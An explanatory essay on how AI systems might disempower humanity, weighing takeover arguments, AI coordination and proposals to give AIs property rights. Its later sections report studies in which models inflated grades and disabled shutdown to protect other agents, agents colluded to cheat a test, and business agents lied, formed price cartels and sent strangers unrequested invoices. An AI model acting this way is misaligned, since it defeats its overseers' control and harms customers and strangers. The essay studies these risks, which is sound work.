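Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if none of them were smarter than a talented person. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. On the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, so there could soon be billions of them.

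Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach us only through the internet. We would be right to worry if those people wanted to bring down our civilisation. Karnofsky expects that the systems would mostly behave well until they had servers that humans couldn't switch off, perhaps with help from people they had persuaded or threatened. Revolutions often begin this way, with little open fighting until the rebels think they can win, so people might see warning signs but have no time to act on them.

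Karnofsky's numbers look more plausible now. He imagined the first human-level system arriving around 2036, while Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could already run tens of millions of the strongest agents, or more. But his argument assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. If so, only their total number matters, and it makes no difference that they come from different companies. Otherwise, the objection that different companies' systems would keep each other in check still stands.

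Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power even if AI systems gained a great deal of it. Someone can become able to do more without gaining power over others. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose out. They could come under illegitimate control, lose the means to build good lives, or lose their say in the direction of civilisation. One of these losses can happen without the others. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, people might live well but would have no say in most of what happened.

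AI systems could seek control over people to use their work or to stop them from interfering. Systems so capable that people are useless and harmless to them would have neither reason, and systems that are too weak couldn't take control. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". AI would pass through it if its abilities grew smoothly, but perhaps any system able to control people would already be too capable to need them.

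AI systems could therefore exploit people only inside that zone. Above it, they might still take the land and energy people live on, which doesn't require controlling what people do. How much they took would depend on their goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice on a share trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

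Even inside the zone, AI systems might prefer trade if fighting would cause them heavy losses, as American settlers often did. People under attack could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled and perhaps ally with others. This might not restore their control, but it could make trade the better choice for the attacker.

Bales lists ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, including that people will fail to control the systems' goals, that such systems will outnumber people, and that force will work better than cooperation. Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten, and some tend to go together, so it would be unfair to judge the argument by the chance that all ten are true. That chance would be only about one in nine if each claim were 80% likely and independent of the rest. Bales concludes that the matter is unsettled, and guesses that AI won't seek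 power insatiably. Another of the ten claims, that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems, seems more likely than it did in 2024, now that programmers routinely let AI agents act on their computers.

### Would AI systems take each other's side?

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems cooperating against humans, and they would have to be able to act together to be a ruling class. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which this happens openly. Robots with legal rights form unions, replace most human workers, and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Industries then serve robots, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. The scenario isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it illustrates how a robot majority could be disastrous for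 people even if the robots never planned to kill them.

Human revolutionaries have to find each other, build trust and watch for informers. Copies of one AI model are alike enough to skip most of that, and they need only seconds to share what they learn.

But whether they would work together depends on what each copy wants. Suppose a million copies can each put 1 unit of effort into a joint project, and each unit produces 2 units of benefit, split evenly among the copies. If each copy wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, it values the whole benefit and contributes. If each wants only to finish its own customer's task, it values only its own share, which is 2 millionths of a unit for each unit it puts in, so it contributes nothing. Mancur Olson used similar reasoning to explain why large groups of people often fail to act on their common interests. Copies might get around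 the problem if each reasoned that the others would decide as it did.

Today's AI systems are closer to the copies that work only for their own customers. Developers train them to be useful to their users. An instance usually works on one task and stops when the task ends, so it gains little from helping other instances. Systems from rival companies, or agents bargaining for a buyer and a seller, have opposing instructions.

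There is some evidence that language models favour text written by other models. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Walter Laurito and colleagues adapted a method for studying discrimination in hiring. They asked language models, including GPT-4, to choose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently leaned towards the option a model had described. The difference between models and people was clearest for GPT-4's product descriptions, which models chose nearly nine times in ten and a small group of human judges chose a little over a third of the time. The gap was smaller for papers and films, where people also tended to prefer the model's text.

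The models may prefer AI-written text because they find it clearer, as people find a familiar accent easier to follow, so the preference isn't much evidence of loyalty to other AI systems. If AI agents did the buying and hiring, it could still harm people who wrote their own adverts and applications, but those who gained would mostly be people who used AI to write theirs.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested for something closer to loyalty: whether a model would protect another AI agent. In some scenarios, the model had to grade the other agent's work, knowing that a bad grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others, it had to move or delete files on a server that also held the other model's weights, the numbers that determine how that model behaves. Nobody told it to protect the other agent. It only learnt, for example from company files,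 how well the two had worked together in the past.

All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested, from six companies, sometimes protected another AI agent from being shut down. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other agent had been cooperative. Some models inflated grades only when they thought no humans were watching, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

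A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the eight models and found the same tendency, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job over a bad grade. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent. So the behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among machines. It would still be a problem for anyone using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because a supervisor that protects others from bad grades can't be relied on to evaluate them.

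The replication's evidence is mixed on whether the tendency will grow as models improve. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected others more often than larger ones did. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 less so. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, at least in Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the cases where that model misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification. The workplaces were invented, and a model might behave differently in a real one.

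Agents have also coordinated without permission outside loyalty experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes worked together in July 2026 to cheat on a test. Their cooperation doesn't necessarily mean they shared interests opposed to those of humans.

### If AI systems stayed loyal to people

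If developers made every AI system do what its user wanted, the systems would have no interests of their own to pursue as a class, and power would belong to whoever gave the orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people as a whole could still lose influence, because each system would serve one user's aims while the economy and the state drifted away from what people in general wanted. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a loyal AI adviser would correctly tell each of the four firms to replace its workers, but all four would end up worse off.

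Loyal systems could also help people out of such traps. AI systems that all four firms trusted could enforce an agreement not to replace workers, by identifying any firm that broke it and making sure it paid a fine. But once AI was cheap enough, the firms would have no reason to make such an agreement. The workers' own AI systems could advise them to object, but the workers would have little bargaining power left.

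Borretti doubts that AI systems would stay loyal to people, because a far more capable mind might come to see its obligations to them as a compulsion it should be cured of. This is a guess, since nobody has built such a mind. Humans, at least, don't usually want to stop loving their children once they understand why evolution made them do so.

Borretti's other worry applies even if the systems stay loyal. They might look after everyone perfectly, but people would still be unable to resist them, which is the objection republican philosophers make to a kind slaveholder. People could avoid this position if they were still able to inspect the systems, correct them and switch them off. Keeping those abilities would mean practising skills they no longer needed and accepting slower decisions, and the better the systems behaved, the harder it would be to persuade people to make that effort.

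## Would property rights protect people who no longer produce anything?

When machines do all the work, people can still live off their land, shares and savings, as long as nobody takes them. In Thompson's account, an ASI would take them because people who produce nothing have no future output to tax. Borretti expects a government at war to do the same. But some writers think AI systems would leave unproductive people's property alone out of self-interest.

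In his 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values", the economist Robin Hanson suggested that living among much more capable machines would be like retiring abroad. Retirees with no skills to sell to the locals can still live comfortably on their savings if their neighbours obey the law, which matters more than whether those neighbours share their values. Hanson thought people could do well if AI systems kept the peace with them under the same law that the systems used among themselves.

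Guive Assadi gives a reason why AI systems might want the same laws to apply to everyone. Assadi is chief of staff at Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize, and so shares their stake in the optimistic view.

### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

Leaving out federal property, Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People would stop working and investing for things they might lose, leaving the looters less to buy.

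Game theorists call an option a focal point if people settle on it because each expects the others to. Assadi describes the rule that everyone keeps what they legally own as a focal point. Traders who rely on it don't have to like each other or be equally strong. Even if human work had become worthless, AI systems that robbed people would weaken the rule that protected the systems' own wealth.

This gives AI systems a reason for restraint only if they have wealth to protect. Assadi therefore wants the law to let them earn wages, refuse work and own property, once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. A paperclip maximiser could then take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips. That might get it more paperclips than a risky revolt would.

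Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. A civil war was going on at the same time, so these losses can't all be attributed to the policy. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so War Communism is good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous, but much weaker evidence about robbing people who produce nothing.

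### Three other rules

Assadi considers three other rules that AI systems might prefer. Under one, a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no trading partners to frighten, so Assadi's argument gives it no reason to spare anyone.

Whether one system could get that far ahead depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development without more chips. Economists describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent years, but developers were also adding chips and data during that time. With a fixed stock of chips, he puts the chance of runaway progress at only 5% to 10%. He wrote that around the start of 2026, before the steep rise that Anthropic reports in the share of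 its research led by Claude. That rise doesn't show that r is above 1, but the feedback loop has started sooner than his estimate might suggest.

Another rule would give property only to those with superhuman skill at coordinating. Assadi doubts that AI systems would coordinate well enough to do without property rights among themselves. Even perfectly rational parties fail to strike bargains when they can't prove what they know or commit to keeping a promise. Two AI systems could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. A gap in skill also doesn't by itself lead to robbery. Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it coordinates hundreds of thousands of workers with software he may never understand.

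The last rule is that AIs can own things and humans can't. Assadi points out that most ways of dividing the world in two don't produce a war between the groups, and that mixed alliances of humans and AIs are just as possible. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make a division between humans and AIs more likely, because it would give all the AIs the same grievance. In 1804, after the slave revolt in Haiti, the country's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

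The case is therefore strongest if AI improves slowly, if there are many kinds of AI with different abilities, and if they develop inside human companies and courts. Assadi accepts that if a powerful society of AIs met humanity suddenly, it would be more like the British in Tasmania.

### Eggs and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. They answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many comparably capable AIs. One might get far ahead, or several might build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals.

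They also think that a society of many AIs could respect property and still rob people. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't think he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. In the same way, AI systems could respect each other's property while taking humans' property. They might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds. Humans couldn't take part in deals that relied on such checks, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy mind from one designed to cheat them.

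Finally, people would have no means of enforcing their claims. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when or how the humans there would take over, but it would be strange if they never did.

Assadi answers some of this by arguing that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting a mind may not settle much, and that the hen has never understood what property is. But people with severe dementia keep their houses and savings although they can neither defend them nor follow the paperwork. One reason is that anybody might end up in their position, and farmers don't have that reason to protect hens.

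### Could an AI expect to be next?

The disagreement is about what AI systems would learn from seeing people robbed. Many AIs would have reason to fear being robbed themselves if the lesson were that the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful, but none would if it were only that AIs may rob humans.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected to Assadi that AI systems could cut out everyone who did nothing useful, and the ones still working would be safe. Assadi replied that the working ones won't always be useful. Suppose there are weak, medium and strong AIs. One day the weak ones will be obsolete but still own what they earned, just as the humans did. They therefore shouldn't want a rule that cuts out those who don't work.

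AI systems do become obsolete quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. But a system that could buy itself a better mind might avoid becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan answers that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains didn't evolve to be. This seems right, at least for some time.

Assadi also thinks the strongest AIs might refrain from robbing humans, even with nothing to fear themselves, because weaker AIs would fear being robbed next. If the strongest systems did 60% of the work and robbed the humans, the weaker ones doing the other 40% might strike or demand higher pay. Filan points out that the strong systems could wipe out the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thinks the weak ones might threaten to wreck their own data centres first, and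 that an economy would probably always want some small, cheap models for simple jobs.

Filan's best counterexample was pigs. By Assadi's logic, people who expect to live alongside superior AIs should stop killing pigs to set a good precedent, but hardly anybody does. Filan's impression is that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian, but answered that most humans have never considered how AI might one day treat them, whereas AI systems will always know that better ones are coming.

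English history suggests that a government can take one group's property without going on to take everyone else's. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed the monasteries, which lived largely on rent, and took their land, a large share of all the land in England. In 1547 the next government also took the endowments of chantries, which paid priests to say masses for the dead. But it didn't take the estates of ordinary landowners, many of whom had bought monastic land, and the buyers kept that land even when Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s. American settlers' titles likewise stayed secure while their government was taking Native land. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one set of owners can be robbed without the others losing confidence in property.

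Still, if people own only a small share of all wealth, a small expected loss could be enough to deter AI systems from seizing it. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI then has 1/(1 − h) times as much as before. If it expects the seizure to cause it to lose a fraction L of that, because the economy shrinks or because it may be robbed in turn, it expects to end up with (1 − L)/(1 − h) times what it started with. It gains only if L is smaller than h.

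| Share of wealth that people own | AI's holdings after a seizure, compared with before | Expected loss that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times as much | More than 90% |
| 50% | Twice as much | More than 50% |
| 10% | 1.11 times as much | More than 10% |
| 3% | 1.03 times as much | More than 3% |

When people own 3% of the world's wealth, an AI would hold back if seizing their share added 4 percentage points to its own chance of losing everything. When people own 90%, almost no added risk would be enough to deter it. Under Assadi's argument, then, people would be safest after losing most of their share and least safe at the start, when they own nearly everything. Early on, something else would have to protect them, such as their power to punish theft or the value of their work.

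The argument also covers only takings that alarm other owners. Many governments tax land every year without frightening investors. A 2% annual tax on land that its owners don't use productively would apply equally to humans and AIs but fall mostly on humans. It would take half the value of their land in about 35 years, without giving any AI reason to worry about the precedent.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

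Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have property, but their argument relies on trade. It concerns misaligned AIs that are hard to control but could still lose a fight with humans. Under present law, such a system is its maker's property. The maker can delete it or change its goals at will, and has good reason to, since a system pursuing its own goals wastes expensive computing power. Police and courts would side with the maker. The system therefore expects to lose everything unless it acts before people do.

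In the game, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means permanently stopping the other from pursuing its goals. For humans, switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for AIs, 0 for humans |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 for AIs, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, since they already expect humans to attack.

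The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would give a different game. Sekatskaya (2026) supports their view of the incentives, arguing in *Against Coercion* that threatening capable systems with modification or deletion pushes them to hide their real goals, and proposes a social contract between humans and AIs instead.

A law against deleting AI systems could work only if the payoff from a surprise attack were large enough. Suppose the law raises what AIs get from obeying people to 1,500 and leaves the people who exploit them with 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war that would bring them 1,000, and humans prefer this to leaving the AIs alone, which would bring humans 3,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to give up fighting, which would leave humans with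 less than 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the promise, since each unit of protection for the AIs reduces what people get.

Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Today neither could rely on the other to deliver, and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems three kinds of rights:

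- **Contract**, so that each side can sue if the other doesn't deliver.
- **Property**, so that an AI can keep what it earns.
- **Tort**, so that it can claim damages from someone who harms it or its belongings, and people can't get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small sale. If each side gains 3 from every sale, then after 1,667 sales each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. An attack would end the sales, so both sides do better by continuing to trade.

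Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But discounting could make attacking the better choice however many trades lay ahead. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, that is a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, so a fairly patient AI would keep the peace. If they trade once a week, it is about 0.97 a year, and an AI that saw a 5% risk each year of losing its position to a rival would attack.

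The prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 in the game, but people who trade for years and save what they earn become more profitable to rob. If each trade is worth no more than the last, the gain from robbing them grows while the value of continuing to trade with them does not. Trade would therefore give less protection to people saving for a time when nobody would hire them than to people who spent their income.

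Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. In Salib and Goldstein's game, too, attacking remains the best reply to an opponent who is about to attack, even with the new rights. They therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that chance would signal that people mean to cooperate.

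### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would "generate no human safety" if AI systems had no use for anything people could offer. People could sell their land and minerals, but only until the AI systems had bought all they wanted. After that, the protection would depend on human work keeping some value through comparative advantage. Assadi's argument doesn't need human work to keep its value, because he assumes that people will live entirely off their property and that AI systems won't want to hire them for anything.

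The damage people could do even in a losing fight might also give them some protection. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. Matthew Barnett similarly argues that war wastes resources the two sides could have divided, so AI systems with a lawful way to pursue their goals would usually prefer to compromise.

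The same calculation applies when people are certain to lose. If the war still destroys 20%, the AI systems end up with 80%, so they would do no worse by keeping the peace and leaving people with up to 20%. If they could win while destroying only 1%, people could keep at most 1%. In a vastly richer economy, 1% might be plenty, but a sufficiently powerful AI could push that share towards zero.

Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring AI attacks with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if one occurred. This would hurt AI systems far more than people, who can do most of their computing on older hardware. But AI systems would have a strong reason to find and disable the system before attacking, and people would have to trust whoever controlled it.

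### The case against AI rights

Salib and Goldstein consider the most obvious objection, that rights would make dangerous systems stronger. An AI that could still lose a war might keep the peace, grow rich, and use the money to become too strong to lose and no longer need to trade. If it then went to war, people would have given up their chance of winning.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have to disclose how they use computing power, and they couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if it had harmed nobody yet. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold any right to privacy or to make unlimited copies of themselves. They argue that only an AI with something to lose can be fined, so the rights have to come first. But the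 duties work only while people can detect violations and collect the fines, and the systems that most need restraining are the best at hiding what they do.

Rights granted to AI systems may also be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein expect that if AI systems did something terrifying, people would quickly unite to revoke their rights. That may be true after an attempted takeover, but gradual disempowerment may never include an event that alarming. By the time people wanted to revoke the rights, AI systems might own the hospitals and power stations people rely on.

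Other critics worry more about companies than about AI systems. After the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons", more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, and two legal scholars argued that year that companies could use this status to escape liability for harm their machines did. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

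Property rights would also leave companies with little reason to build AI systems that kept their wages. Assadi expects companies to build only systems that want to hand their wages over, so companies would have a commercial reason to get alignment right. Filan objected on AXRP that if companies could build such systems, nobody would need the property rights. Assadi answered that the first systems may be easy to align, but values could drift as AI systems built and copied later generations, and people would want legal protection in place by then. He also suggested a compromise in which the maker keeps a share of the system's earnings.

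### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a less radical arrangement called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking the action to the company. This partly addresses the worry about liability, since a court could trace the action to the human owners.

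It also deals with the problem of deciding which AI to punish. In one example, someone asks Claude to speed up their home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI calls because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to approving the route. If everything an AI earned stayed in an A-corp, the court could fine the A-corp. Its managers would lose money they needed for their own goals, which would give them a reason to watch the agents they used.

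If such companies did well, they could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues accept this danger but argue that the income from automation would otherwise probably go to the few firms that develop AI. They would tax A-corps and pay the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. They suggest that a tax might discourage AI systems less than it discourages people, who respond partly by taking more time off. But an AI-run company could respond in other ways, such as by moving to a country with lower taxes, which would be far easier for it than for a factory.

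They also expect voters to keep A-corps from becoming too powerful. Voters could ban them from critical sectors, let a company grow only as it built up a good record, or require developers to train their systems differently so that the systems didn't all end up with the same goals. These are sensible rules, but people would have to pass them while their votes still had influence. Human ownership doesn't remove the danger either. An owner who understood nothing about the business would be in the same position as Borretti's shareholders, and one who did understand it could keep the profits.

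Taxes would matter even if Assadi is right, because secure property rights protect only people who own something. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. If their work became worthless, they would need a regular income from taxes on AI-run companies or on the rich. A moderate, predictable tax needn't undermine confidence in property, as rich countries show. But Olson's settled bandit had an army to collect his share, while people who produced nothing would have to rely on a government that could still make the companies pay.

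## Do today's AI systems already gain at people's expense?

AI agents already bargain for people, run small businesses and manage staff, and some of them have left people worse off, though no AI system today taxes people or seizes their land. The gain can go to the agent, to the person or company using it, or to the company that sells it, and sometimes nobody gains.

### Bargaining with unequal agents

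Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, in which AI agents did all the trading. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees met to hand over the goods.

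Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods, and only one counted. In two versions, everybody's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also made about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

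The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku got them. That is too few people to prove much, and they may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. They could compare the results of all four versions, but in an ordinary market, a seller who got $38 for a bike would never learn that a better agent could have got $65.

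The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found better opportunities, and Anthropic accepts that this could overstate the price gap. But the participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and companies trading for profit would have more reason to exploit an advantage.

The people with Opus agents gained, and the agents themselves got almost nothing. The exception was an agent that paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls after its user told it to buy itself a present for under $5. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on the agent's behalf.

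The company selling the agents could gain more dependably than either trader. Suppose a better agent is worth $2.50 on an item and costs $1 more to use. If only the seller has one, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer loses $2.50. If the buyer gets one too, the price returns to its original level, each trader is $1 worse off, and the AI company has taken in $2 more. A trader who then went back to the cheaper agent alone would save $1 but lose $2.50. This example overstates the traders' losses if better agents also find trades that nobody would otherwise have made.

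### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints by email. In an "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. The table shows the balances and conduct reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with a few details from earlier tests.

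| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games, ignored valid refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
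| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price cartels |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie saved the vending business 35 cents a can at that supplier's expense.

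The cartels came at customers' expense, though the models also cheated each other. Inc. Russia describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, when a bottle cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. After the agreement collapsed, customers paid one cent less per bottle, still 64 cents above cost.

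Opus 5 also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them and threatening a price war if they refused. An earlier Anthropic model did this more openly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about a competitor: "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

More capable models have not consistently behaved worse. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 colluded less. Fable 5 then formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 was in a cartel in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and turned it down. All these models came from one company, and collusion rose and fell several times across its 2026 releases, so how a developer trains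 a model seems to matter a great deal.

GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so deceit isn't necessary to do well. The profits are still worrying, because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 earned less than Anthropic models that colluded more. A shop owner who looked only at the final balance would pick Opus 5 over Opus 5.5, so Anthropic would have a harder time selling its better-behaved model.

No real customer lost anything in these tests, and the models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard the results as observations, not a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson still takes them seriously because, he says, people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that models can.

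### Real money and real strangers

Some tests involve real people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models a computer, a bank account with $300 and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now," then let them run for 72 hours.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public software code and emailed the code's owners about it. When its email provider blocked further messages, it switched to the payments company Stripe, which emails customers whenever somebody bills them. It sent 50 strangers invoices of $49 to $599, totalling $12,350, for audits they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning, it questioned whether this was too aggressive, then called it "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. One recipient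 complained of getting about three emails a day. Grok also sent $81 of unrequested invoices after reaching its own email limit.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. The seven businesses earned nothing except $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and running the models cost around $2,800. The strangers lost time and the researchers lost money, while only the companies that sold the computing clearly gained.

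Newer models did little better in Make Me a Million-Bench, a contest Andon Labs published in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which removed the methods Qwen and Grok had relied on. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent little. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a loss of about $2,740.

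These agents were bad at making money honestly, and two of Bottleneck's agents were willing to cheat. An agent that can't find customers has little to lose by annoying strangers, while one with a profitable business has a reputation to protect. More capable agents might therefore resort to this kind of clumsy cheating less often, or they might cheat well enough that nobody complains.

### Working for an AI agent

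Since early 2026, services such as RentAHuman have let AI agents hire people for errands and other in-person tasks. People list what they can do and what they charge, and an agent books them through software. The agent spends its user's money on the user's errand, so the user is effectively the employer. The worker may not know who the user is, which could make it hard to complain about an unpaid or dangerous job. This anonymity would also help an agent that was acting for itself, since the task would look much the same to the worker.

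Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a longer-term case of people working for an AI manager. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

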